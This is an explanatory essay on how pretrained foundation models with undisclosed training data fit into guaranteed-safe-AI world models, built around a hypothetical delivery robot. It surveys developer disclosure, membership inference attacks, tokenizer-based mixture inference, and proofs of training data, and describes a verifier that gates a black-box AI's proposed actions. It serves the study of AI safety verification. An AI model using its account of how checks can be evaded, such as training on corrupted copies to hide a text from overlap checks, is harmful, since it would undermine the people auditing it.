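# Pretrained foundation models with unknown training data as parts of verified world models

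## How a pretrained model enters a safety argument

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developer pretrains on broad data, much of it text and images from the web, and that other people reuse for many tasks. A company that builds robots can ask a vision-language model (a foundation model that accepts images and text together) what a camera shows, and get useful answers without training anything itself. However, the company normally cannot look at the model's training data. This is an inconvenience in ordinary engineering, but a harder problem for anyone who wants to prove that the robot is safe, because guarantees for learned components often apply only to inputs like those the component learned from.

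These proofs share a three-part structure, which David Dalrymple and co-authors set out in 2024 under the name guaranteed safe AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. The safety specification states, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

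In *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, co-author Nora Ammann described the three parts as a gate. An AI system, which may be a complete black box, proposes an action. The verifier uses the world model to work out the action's consequences, and the action goes ahead only if the chance of violating the specification is below a threshold that people set beforehand.

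The verifier's proof bounds the chance of harm only if the world model is right about the things that matter, which the proof does not establish. Ammann argues that this is acceptable because the assumptions are at least explicit, so critics can dispute specific ones. A black-box system also rests on many assumptions, but nobody has written them down.

A pretrained model can propose plans or form part of the world model that the verifier uses to check them. Mistakes in proposing are tolerable because a bad plan still has to pass the verifier. But if the world model is mistaken, the verifier may certify, with a valid proof, a plan that is safe only in a mistaken version of the street. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether the AI and the world model might fail together. Ben Goldhaber, another co-author, expected some correlation because developers train many systems on much the same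 human record, and he relied on the world model being a separate representation that people can audit. That is a fair answer for equations, but it helps much less where part of the world model is itself a network pretrained on the web, because an auditor can interpret very little of it.

### A delivery robot

A hypothetical robot carries parcels along pavements at up to 1 metre per second. It brakes at 1 metre per second squared and decides twice a second whether to drive or brake. The specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches a person.

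Half of its world model, the motion physics, is written by hand. Suppose somebody comes within five metres just after the robot has made a decision. The robot drives on for half a second, covering 0.5 metres, then brakes for another second, covering another 0.5 metres. A person walking towards it at 2 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time. The gap closes by 4 metres, so the robot stops one metre from the person. Anyone can check this calculation and object to its assumptions. For example, a cyclist goes faster than 2 metres per second, wet leaves lengthen the braking distance, and people step out of doorways that are closer than five metres.

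The other half is a pretrained vision-language model. It receives the camera image and outputs the probability that a person is within five metres. The robot brakes whenever this probability exceeds 1 per cent, but there is no calculation we can check to confirm it.

The example throughout is a hard input, a person in fog using an unusual mobility device that is low and hand-cranked. The outline doesn't match that of a pedestrian or a standard wheelchair, and the fog removes most of the contrast. Suppose the model outputs 0.4 per cent. The robot then drives on without ever applying the braking formula, even though the formula is correct.

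### How much a world model can be worth

Dalrymple and co-authors rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if somebody built it successfully.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None that is explicit; the assumptions about the world stay buried in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models (models that give probabilities for what follows from an intervention), which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists wrote |
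| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | No particular world model; the safety property holds in all possible worlds |

The black-box simulator ranks lowest among the options that include a world model. Its users can test it as often as they like, but they cannot inspect the reasons for its predictions. Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that very little can be said about how a black-box model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

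She also said that builders can mix levels, using as much rigour as each part allows and making more allowance for uncertainty elsewhere. The robot's physics could reach level 3, and perhaps level 4 for the brakes, while its perception is stuck at level 1. The rigour of the physics does not make up for the weakness of the perception, because whether the robot brakes at all depends on the network's output.

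For mixtures, the 2024 framework also requires the world model to represent each part's domain of applicability, meaning the conditions under which that part can be relied on. Most of the difficulty of this subject comes from that requirement. An engineer can write down the conditions for the braking formula (level ground, dry surface, load under 30 kilograms), but it is not obvious what to write for the vision-language model. The traditional candidate is the training support, roughly the region of inputs that the training data could have come from, and an outsider has no way to tell which possible camera images fall inside it.

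A system is of little use if its builder declares the model out of its domain whenever there is any doubt. A robot held to that rule would never leave the depot. Ammann pointed out that, in screening new chemicals for toxicity, it is easy to write a model that is always uncertain, but then nobody may synthesise anything.

### Three places for a pretrained model

A convenient form for mixed world models is the probabilistic program, a program that makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over its possible runs. Two constructs do the work. *Sample* draws a value from a distribution. *Factor* raises or lowers the weight of the current run according to how well it fits some evidence or constraint. To get an answer one runs the program many times, adds up the weights of the runs that end in a given result, and divides by the total weight of all runs. A deep probabilistic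 program is a probabilistic program that contains neural networks among its parts. In the robot's case one step of the program factorises as

p(h, x′ | image, x, a) = q(h | image) · f(x′ | x, a),

where h is 1 if a person is within five metres and 0 otherwise, x and x′ are the robot's position and speed before and after the step, and a is the action. The network supplies q and the hand-written physics supplies f.

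A foundation model can relate to such a program in three ways, and unknown training data do not matter equally in all of them.

A pretrained model can write the program that serves as the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a loop in which a large language model writes a world model in PRISM, a formal language for probabilistic systems. A model checker, software that computes whether such a model satisfies a specification, returns counterexamples, and the language model revises the program. The paper is a research agenda, and nobody has yet built the whole loop. Its example is also a package-delivery agent, in a warehouse. When somebody blocks a corridor, the language model refines the specification and regenerates the program, and the checker examines the result before the agent plans with it.

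The training data matter least in this role because an expert can read the finished program and reject it, whoever or whatever wrote it. But a readable program may still be wrong. Delgrange describes an agent that trained in the main corridor and then finds a rarely visited shortcut, which its world model predicts to be safe. Forklifts use the shortcut, but the agent has never encountered one there. He proposes that the verifier mark the route as uncertified, which again applies the domain-of-applicability demand. This is feasible because the agent has a record of where it has been.

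The foundation model can also supply one conditional distribution inside a program that people wrote, as it does for the robot. *PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language with the same form, built for chains of language-model calls rather than for robots. In this language, *sample* is a call to a language model, and *factor* scores the run so far.

In their worked example, the task is to write a Python function that computes the nth centred hexagonal number. One language-model call drafts a plan, another judges whether the plan is correct, a third writes the code, and a linter (a tool that flags suspicious code) adds its own score. Of five runs, three produced the same wrong formula and one produced the right one, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong formula. After weighting, the right formula had a probability of 0.99988.

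That number deserves some suspicion, even though the answer was correct. It is the probability that the program assigns, and a linter cannot check the formula for hexagonal numbers, so presumably the language model's scores mostly determined how the plans were ranked. If the model had given a wrong plan a high score, the program could have given the wrong formula just as high a probability. Mandel and colleagues avoid the word "verifier", which is common in this literature for such scoring steps, because it suggests a soundness that the steps do not have. The robot's q has the same weakness, because the program will propagate 0.4 per cent exactly through the physics whether or not it was a sensible number.

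Finally, the foundation model can be the whole simulator. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists several such systems. Google's Gemini Robotics team reports evaluating its robot policies in a simulator based on Veo, a video-generation model. WorldEval and WorldGym also replace a hand-built simulator with an action-conditioned video model. In WorldGym, a vision-language model then scores the generated videos, so both the simulation and the scoring rely on pretrained models.

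An older and smaller experiment gives an idea of how such simulators fail. Mao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models*, built a world model without training anything themselves. A pretrained segmentation network located the objects in each image, and a language model (GPT-3.5 or Gemma) read their past positions and the actions taken, then predicted the next positions as a list of numbers. On one of the two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart, the predictions were often good. Ten steps ahead, with the pole near upright and one past observation as input, the average error in the pole's angle was 6.2 degrees with GPT-3.5 and 4.9 with Gemma, compared with 25.5 for a conventional world model trained on the task. But with four past observations, a falling pole and thirty steps to predict, GPT-3.5's average error was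 113.8 degrees, about three times that of the conventional model. Both language models are obsolete, and a current one would surely do better. The method gives its user no way to know beforehand which of the two situations applies.

In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety, since errors in observation, memory or dynamics can each lead to an unsafe decision. Mao and colleagues make the same criticism of the usual measure, the average error over all pixels. Predicting a car's position wrong by a few pixels barely changes the average, but it may be the difference between a near miss and a collision.

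### What ARIA is building

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs a programme on this general plan called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple started the programme and Ammann now directs it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the part that would have funded specialised machine learning because general models were improving so fast that he expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive by default. That part's £18 million went instead to mathematical tools for software and hardware verification as well as for physical systems.

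In the programme's new thesis (*Safeguarded AI*, May 2026), Ammann requires the modelling language to be able to express neural networks. The thesis treats each network as a continuous function whose internal tensor structure should stay visible so that algorithms can use it. For proofs about systems with neural controllers, Ammann bets on neural certificates, which are learned mathematical objects whose existence implies the desired property. These certificates are far easier to check than to find.

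Both ideas concern what a network computes, so they could in principle establish that the robot's vision-language model never outputs less than 1 per cent on any image within some mathematically defined set. They do not establish which images contain a person, which is what matters in the case of the mobility device in the fog.

### The error per step

Suppose, then, that the verifier accepts the network as a component with a known rate of error. Call it an error when a person is within five metres and the robot does not brake, and suppose that at each decision the probability of an error, given that none has happened so far, is at most ε. The probability of getting through the first decision without error is at least 1 − ε, the probability of getting through the second as well is at least (1 − ε)², and over n decisions the guarantee is

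P(no error in n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Dalrymple and co-authors give this bound. It applies even if the errors are not independent, as long as ε holds at every step whatever error-free history came before. If ε is only an average for each step taken on its own, the safe bound is the slightly weaker 1 − nε.

For n = 100 decisions, the guarantee is about 0.905 if ε, the error rate per decision, is 0.001, and about 0.366 if ε is 0.01. At two decisions per second, 100 decisions cover only fifty seconds of driving. An eight-hour shift has 57,600 decisions, and a 99 per cent guarantee for the shift would require an ε of about 0.00000017, or one error in nearly six million decisions.

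This may be too pessimistic when a person stands still, because an error is not yet an accident and the robot checks again half a second later. It could miss the person in seven decisions in a row and still stop short. But if the person approaches at 2 metres per second, a single miss can use up the spare metre. The second check is also not independent of the first, because the same device is operating in the same fog.

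A low average error rate also doesn't guarantee that the network is reliable in fog. Suppose one run in a hundred takes place in fog, and the network errs in a tenth of its decisions there and never errs otherwise. Its average error rate is 0.001, and the chance of a hundred decisions without error, over all runs, is about 0.99, which is better than the bound requires. For a run in fog, that chance is about 3 in 100,000.

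The arithmetic is easy once ε is known, but obtaining ε is difficult. An engineer can measure it for the brakes under conditions that the engineer can list. For the vision-language model, someone has to explain how ε was obtained and which inputs it holds for, without knowing what data the model was trained on.

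## What outsiders can learn about a model's pretraining data

The robot's builder may be unable to find out what the vision-language model was trained on, for three reasons. The developer may keep the data secret. It may publish so much data that nobody can say what it all contains. Or the published list of sources may not match the data used in training, because the developer filtered the sources, added examples generated by other models, or trained the network to imitate a larger one. A law that forces companies to publish their data can end the secrecy, but billions of photographs would still be hard to examine.

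### What developers disclose

Developers usually keep their pretraining data secret. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities regularly score large developers on 100 indicators of openness. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes in the scoring, since only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and several became stricter. Also, only 7 companies submitted their own reports, half as many as the year before. These changes make it hard to tell how much more secretive the companies have become.

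The scores for training data are easier to interpret. Five indicators cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any third party has direct access to the data, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to rebuild the collection. The 13 companies earned 15 per cent of these points on average, and eight earned none. IBM earned all five, and without IBM the average would be about 8 per cent.

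However, IBM's model accepts only text. Seven of the scored models accept images and reply in text, like the robot's model. Of their developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI scored zero for data properties, Meta disclosed only the size of its data, and Writer scored two out of five.

Companies did somewhat better, at 31 per cent, on a separate group of 12 indicators about where the data came from. Wan and colleagues made these easier by asking only for the five largest sources of each kind. AI21 Labs earned 92 per cent of these points but none for data properties. So an outsider can know a good deal about where a company gets its data without knowing how much there is or what it is about. Wan and colleagues attribute some of the secrecy to copyright lawsuits, which make it risky for a company to admit what it has collected. But IBM published everything they asked for about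 its data, so other companies could presumably publish more.

In the European Union, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, providers that do not comply risk a fine. The summary has to follow a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline".

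The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Ireland, searches for these summaries and grades them for transparency and usefulness. It had found 39 in the first week of enforcement. The latest count, in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80, of which the group has graded 64. It also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary and for which it could find none, although it calls that analysis preliminary. A selection gives the picture:

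| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Vision 15B (Microsoft) | C+ | D |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Veo 3.1, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (Google) | no summary found | no summary found |

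Small, open European projects get the top grades. Models that a robot builder is more likely to consider, such as Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Vision, get middling grades for transparency and poor grades for usefulness.

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AIAL, 2026) describes typical defects in the summaries. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which of its dated versions, so outsiders can't look up the pages. The template includes a question about which websites the provider's own crawlers visited, but in August no provider had named any. Some wording was noncommittal, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a given measure to filter illegal content. Google issued one summary for a whole family of models, even where it had trained the models very differently.

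Models for robotics and simulation fare worse than chatbots. AIAL could not find a summary for Gemini Robotics 1.5, any of three versions of Gemini Robotics ER, OpenAI's video model Sora 2, or Veo 3.1, a version of the video model behind Google's robot simulator. Three well-known world models, NVIDIA's Cosmos, Meta's V-JEPA 2 and Google's Genie 3, are not on any of AIAL's lists, so they have neither a grade nor a finding that a summary is due.

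A California law, AB 2013, also requires developers to post summaries of their training data. The company xAI has challenged it in *xAI v. Bonta*.

These summaries are mainly useful to people who want to know whether a company has used their work. Even a perfect one would be only a few pages long, and the robot's builder could not learn from it whether the collection includes hand-cranked mobility devices in fog.

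### When the data are public

A few developers publish all their training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo language models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that relied on this access. The experimenters took documents that a partly trained version of OLMo-2-1B had already seen, gave the model the first 25 tokens of each (a token is a word or part of a word), and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. It often did, especially for software licences and other boilerplate. They then deleted every exact copy of 1,000 such passages from the training data to see whether a model trained without them would still complete them. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google could run this experiment on those companies' models. Published training data also lets people trace a model's output back to documents that resemble it.

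Exact search works well for text but is much less useful for photographs. Suppose the robot's model learned from five billion captioned photographs and the developer published all of them. A person looking at one photograph per second, without sleep, would need 158 years to see them all. The usual alternative is to check a random sample. If somebody looks at 10,000 randomly chosen photographs and sees no hand-cranked device, then with 95 per cent confidence such devices appear in less than 0.03 per cent of the collection. But 0.03 per cent of five billion is 1.5 million, so the collection could still contain anywhere from none to more than a million photographs of such devices.

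The builder could search the captions instead, but a search for mobility devices would miss a photo of one captioned "my uncle at the market". A second network could search the images and flag likely candidates, but it would have to recognise the device in fog. If a network could do this reliably, the builder would use it in the robot.

Even a complete and accurate list of sources can give a wrong idea of what a network was trained on, because developers rarely use a source as they found it. A filter that discards blurred or low-contrast photographs would remove many of those taken in fog. A developer might then add synthetic images to fill gaps, but an image generator trained on few pictures of hand-cranked devices would probably draw an ordinary wheelchair instead.

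In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The teacher's training data then shapes the student without appearing in the student's own data. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, seven disclosed which other models theirs derived from. If the robot's model is a student, the robot's builder needs to know about both the teacher's and the student's training data, but the student's developer may know only about the student's.

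### Testing whether an example was in the training set

If the developer won't describe the training data, an outsider can try to infer something about it from the model. The most-studied technique is membership inference, which Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* as deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set by querying the model. The literature calls these tests attacks because the researchers were concerned about privacy, for instance whether someone could learn that a particular patient was in a hospital's data.

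Most attacks rely on models fitting the examples they have seen slightly better than others. The attacker computes a score T(f, x) for the model f and the example x, often the model's loss on x, which measures how badly it predicted x. If the score falls in a chosen range, the attacker declares x a member of the training set. The true positive rate is the share of members correctly declared members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members wrongly declared members. Without knowing the false positive rate, one cannot tell how strongly a positive result indicates that x was in the training set.

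A common summary of both rates is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen member as more member-like than a randomly chosen non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

Early results on large language models were poor. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public collection called the Pile. No kind of text except computer code gave an AUC above 0.6. The best attack on the largest model reached 0.558 on text from the whole Pile.

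Duan and colleagues found two explanations for why it is hard to tell whether a document was in a model's training data. First, developers train large models on a great deal of data and usually show each example only about once, so a single example leaves little trace. Second, new documents often share long passages with old ones. In Wikipedia articles that were not in the training data, 32.5 per cent of all seven-word sequences occurred somewhere in it, and for code the figure was 76.9 per cent. In such cases it isn't clear whether a document should count as part of the training data.

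These were cheap attacks, and a better one might have done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this at great expense. They used the likelihood ratio attack, in which the attacker trains many additional models, called reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of examples. For any example x, about half of the reference models have seen it and half have not. The attacker can then estimate how the loss on x is distributed in each case and compute

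Λ(x) = p(observed loss | x in the training set) / p(observed loss | x not in the training set).

A high ratio indicates a member. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models for the study and used 128 reference models per attack. When they trained the target in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to its size, the results were these:

| Parameters of the target model | AUC |
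|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

A strong attack beats chance, but never by enough to be of much use for a single example. Attacks get easier when the model trains on the same data repeatedly. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten.

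The errors among the attack's most confident answers are more worrying. Hayes and colleagues found that 287 of the 1,000 examples it flagged most strongly as members were not members. Half of the examples in that pool were members, which is generous to the attack. Suppose only one candidate photograph in a hundred was in the training set. If members were still about 2.5 times as likely to be flagged as non-members (713 to 287), the odds that a flagged photograph is a member would be about 2.5 to 99, a probability of about 2.4 per cent.

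An outsider would do even worse, because Hayes and colleagues knew the target's architecture, its training method and the pool its data came from. But their largest model is tiny by current standards. They found that larger models were more vulnerable when the amount of data stayed fixed, but developers increase model size and data together, and nobody knows the net effect in a model of today's size. The experiments also used only text.

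### Why the false positive rate is out of reach

Suppose somebody invents a much better attack. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that an outsider still could not trust its result on a commercial model. They treat the attack as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model on its data D with the example x left out. The false positive rate is then

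FPR = P( T(f, x) ∈ S ), where f results from training on D without x,

and S is the range of scores that counts as a positive result. The probability is over the randomness of training. To estimate it one has to train models without x and see how often they give a score in S. An outsider does not know D, usually does not know the training procedure either, and could not afford to repeat it.

Instead, people collect examples that cannot have been in the training set, typically ones created after the developer stopped collecting data, and count how often the attack flags them. Zhang and colleagues object that this measures how often the attack wrongly flags many examples on one model, when the relevant probability is how often it would wrongly flag one example across many models trained without it. In their artificial example, models trained without a particular example x have a loss of 0 on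 x half of the time and 1 otherwise, while their loss on every other unseen example is always 1. An attacker who flags any loss below 0.5 is wrong about x half of the time, but a check on the other examples would show a false positive rate of zero.

The more practical problem is that new examples differ from old ones. An article that mentions an event of 2023 cannot have been in data collected in 2017, so an attack may detect the article's date instead of its membership in the training data. Several earlier papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 on data split by date. Duan and colleagues concluded that such differences accounted for much of this apparent success.

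The robot's builder would have the same problem. The obvious non-members are the company's own unpublished photographs, taken from a camera 60 centimetres above the pavement. Photographs from the web look different, so an attack could separate the two groups perfectly without detecting membership.

Zhang and colleagues discuss two refinements, but neither fixes the method. The first selects non-members that more closely resemble the suspected members, but the resulting test has little power and applies to few cases. The second compares a published text with an unpublished draft of it, but other people quote published texts, so the model may have been trained on the quotations and not on the text itself.

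They do describe tests that work, provided that the owner of the data prepares in advance. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. Later, somebody computes the model's loss on the true number and on all the others, and sees where the true number ranks. If the model never saw the article, it has no information about which number the site drew, and therefore

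FPR ≤ k / N,

where N is the number of possible identifiers and a rank among the best k counts as a positive result. The proof is one line: whatever the model is like, no more than k of the N numbers can rank among its best k, and the site drew one at random. With a billion numbers and k = 1,000, the false positive rate is at most one in a million, and nobody has to retrain anything. Watermarks can provide similar guarantees.

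A robot company could plant such markers in photographs that it publishes and might learn years later that a developer had used the photographs, but it can't mark those already on the web. A negative result from this or any other membership test doesn't show that an example was absent, because the model may have retained too little of it for the test to detect.

Membership inference tests whether one particular photograph of a hand-cranked device was in the training set, but the robot's builder wants to know whether there were enough similar ones. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They concluded that the attacks can identify groups of examples that the model has memorised but not which exact example it saw. That makes the attacks poor evidence in court but would bring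 them closer to what the builder needs. But Duan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in language models. When they changed a few words in a training text, the attacks confidently classified the altered text as a non-member. Until somebody explains when each result occurs, the builder can't use a membership test to detect similar examples.

### When a model repeats a text

Zhang and colleagues accept a model's word-for-word reproduction of a long passage as sound evidence that it was trained on the passage, because the model is very unlikely to produce the same text by chance. That conclusion needs careful wording, because the experiments in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) show that a model can complete a text verbatim without having been explicitly trained on it.

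Liu and colleagues trained language models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then collected every 50-token document opening that the model could complete exactly from its first half. The model with 1.6 billion parameters could complete 151,598 such openings. The researchers deleted all exact copies of these passages from the data and trained a new model on the rest. Across the model sizes they tried, the new model could still complete up to 40 per cent of the deleted passages.

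In the strictest version of the deletion, Liu and colleagues removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The model still produced about 1 per cent of the passages, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. When the model still produced a passage after the milder deletion, it was usually because near-copies remained, with a changed word or different punctuation. They found no case of the model producing a complex passage without a close source in its training data.

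One can also deliberately train a model to complete a text exactly without showing it the original. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for the models to have seen, made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, and briefly trained existing models on the copies. In one version they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. Even a model with 500 million parameters then completed the original exactly, although no copy preserved two consecutive tokens of it. A developer could use this method to hide its use of a text from a check for overlapping sequences.

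A successful completion therefore shows that the text or something very close to it was in the data, or that the text was easy to guess. That would be good enough for the robot's builder, who cares about similar examples anyway. But the test rarely succeeds. In the study by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the most strongly flagged examples were true members, and the easiest of these to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. The robot's model is also poorly suited to this test because it takes images as input but doesn't generate them, so it can't complete half a photograph.

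### Estimating the mixture

It may be easier to learn the overall composition of the training data than to determine whether it includes a particular text. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Mixture Inference* that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for the model, reveals information about this composition. Companies often publish the tokenizer even when they keep the model closed, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost.

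Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts from single bytes, counts all neighbouring pairs in its training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The published tokenizer lists the merges in order. Each merge therefore shows which pair was most frequent at that point, and different kinds of text have different frequent pairs.

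Here is a made-up example with only English and code. Suppose pair A occurs 9 times per thousand in English and once per thousand in code, and pair B occurs twice in English and 8 times in code. If the tokenizer merged B before A, and code makes up a share c of the data, then

2(1 − c) + 8c ≥ 9(1 − c) + c,

which gives c ≥ 0.5. At least half of the text was code. Every further merge adds more inequalities of this kind, and together they narrow the possible mixtures. The attacker has only samples of English and code, not the actual training text, so some of the inequalities will conflict slightly. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and use a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find the mixture for which the violations are smallest in total.

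On tokenizers trained to test it, the method's typical error in a language's share was about 0.02 percentage points when the mixture contained five languages. The error was about 1.3 percentage points for broader categories that are harder to tell apart, such as books, web pages and academic papers. Applied to commercial tokenizers, the method indicated that 39 per cent of the training text for GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English, and that about 60 per cent of the training text for GPT-3.5's and Claude's tokenizers was code.

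These percentages describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. For example, the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are copied from GPT-3.5's, so they are evidence about OpenAI's text rather than Meta's. The attacker also has to supply the categories and a sample of each. Byte-pair encoding applies to text, so the attack gives no information about the photographs in a vision-language model's training data.

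### Approximating the data from the weights

When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), outsiders can use them to investigate its training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that compares the weights from before and after finetuning, a further round of training. The method uses gradients, which show how a given document would change the weights, to select the documents from a large public collection that best match the actual change.

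The selection was tested by training a model on it. When sorting news articles by subject, this model reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for a model trained on documents chosen at random and a benchmark of 88 per cent. The method worked even when the public collection contained none of the true training documents.

That last result is impressive, but the method only finds a substitute dataset that teaches a model roughly the same things, and quite different datasets may do that equally well. Even if the substitute for the robot's data contained no hand-cranked devices, the original might have contained thousands. The method also needs the weights from before training. For finetuning these are often available, because the starting point is a public model. Pretraining usually starts from random weights that the developer has no reason to publish, and the method would have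 to explain everything the model learned in pretraining rather than the changes from a short finetuning run.

### Proof from the developer

A cooperative developer could settle much of this by proving what it trained on. Besides handing over the data set, it would have to show an auditor that it used this data and nothing else.

An early proposal, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. During training, the developer records the starting network, the data and the order in which the data was used. The developer hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, and signs it. After that, the developer cannot alter the records without the auditor noticing. The auditor can ask for some or all of the records and repeat the training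 they cover, which must give the same result if the records specify every detail.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license data to developers, adopts a related scheme called proof of learning. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used to reach each checkpoint. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data recorded for the next, and rejects the proof if the resulting weights differ too much from that next checkpoint. Checking every interval would mean repeating the whole training run, so in practice an auditor would have to choose a few.

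Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named the general idea "proof of training data" and added two tools that fit the way developers already train large models. First, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in training, which leaves the developer less room to adjust its account afterwards. Second, the auditor uses the fact that a model fits an example unusually well for a while after training on it. The auditor can look for this effect in the checkpoints from the point where the developer claims to have used the example. Hayes and colleagues later found, similarly, that examples from late in training were easier to detect than early ones. In their experiments, Choi and colleagues caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all the attacks then known from research on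 proof of learning.

Such a proof would cover the data after filtering, including any synthetic examples, so it would largely remove the mismatch between the sources and what the network saw. For a distilled model, it would cover the teacher's answers but not the teacher's own training data. The auditor would also still have five billion photographs to examine. And the developer would have to show its checkpoints to somebody else, which many companies are likely to resist for commercial reasons, according to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. Companies that have not yet named any website they crawled, though the EU template asks for this, are unlikely to do so for a maker of delivery robots.

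## What "training support" can mean for a web-scale model

Even if the developer gave the robot's builder all five billion photographs and proved that the network had trained on exactly those, the builder could not say whether the person in fog lies inside the training support. This is because people use "training support" to mean at least five different sets.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) considers a region of inputs that has probability zero in training but occurs in use. Two worlds can agree on every training example and have opposite right answers everywhere in that region. A learner that sees only the training data behaves identically in both worlds, so in at least one of them it gets a large part of the region wrong. A guarantee based on training data alone must therefore be restricted to a set of inputs that excludes such regions.

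Write x for an input, x₁ to xₙ for the training examples, P for the training distribution and p for its density, which is probability per unit of volume. The five candidates are then:

| Meaning of "support" | The set |
|---|---|
| Finite training set | x₁, …, xₙ and nothing else |
| Mathematical support | every x such that P gives positive probability to each ball around x, however small |
| High-density region | every x with p(x) > λ, for a chosen threshold λ |
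| Neighbourhood of the examples | every x within a distance r of some training example, for a chosen way of measuring distance |
| The model's own support | every output to which the model gives positive probability |

The mathematical support is the smallest closed set that has probability one ("closed" means that the set includes its own boundary). Writers on machine learning often use the term more loosely. For example, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on networks that model their own lack of knowledge, equates inputs outside the support with inputs that differ significantly from the training data.

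### The training set and the distribution behind it

The finite training set has definite members, which membership inference tries to identify, but it is far too small to support a useful guarantee. A greyscale image of a million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256^1,000,000 forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits, so the robot's camera will never exactly reproduce a photograph from the web. Even an image of an ordinary pedestrian in sunshine is outside the training set, as is the image of the person in fog, so a guarantee restricted to this set would never apply.

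To go beyond the listed examples, one needs the distribution P that they came from. Textbooks assume that each example is an independent draw from P. That makes sense for a factory that tests randomly chosen brake pads from its production line, but a web crawl is a single historical collection. The builder could take P to describe what a second crawl on the same day would have found, what the web contained over ten years, or every photograph that people might have put online. If nobody had posted a picture of this mobility device by the day of the crawl, its probability is zero under the first choice but positive under the last. The five billion photographs do not determine which distribution to use, because the same collection could have come from any of these. It could even have come from the distribution that gives each collected photograph an equal probability, whose support is just the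 training set.

Zhao describes pretraining data as a mixture,

P = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_M P_M,

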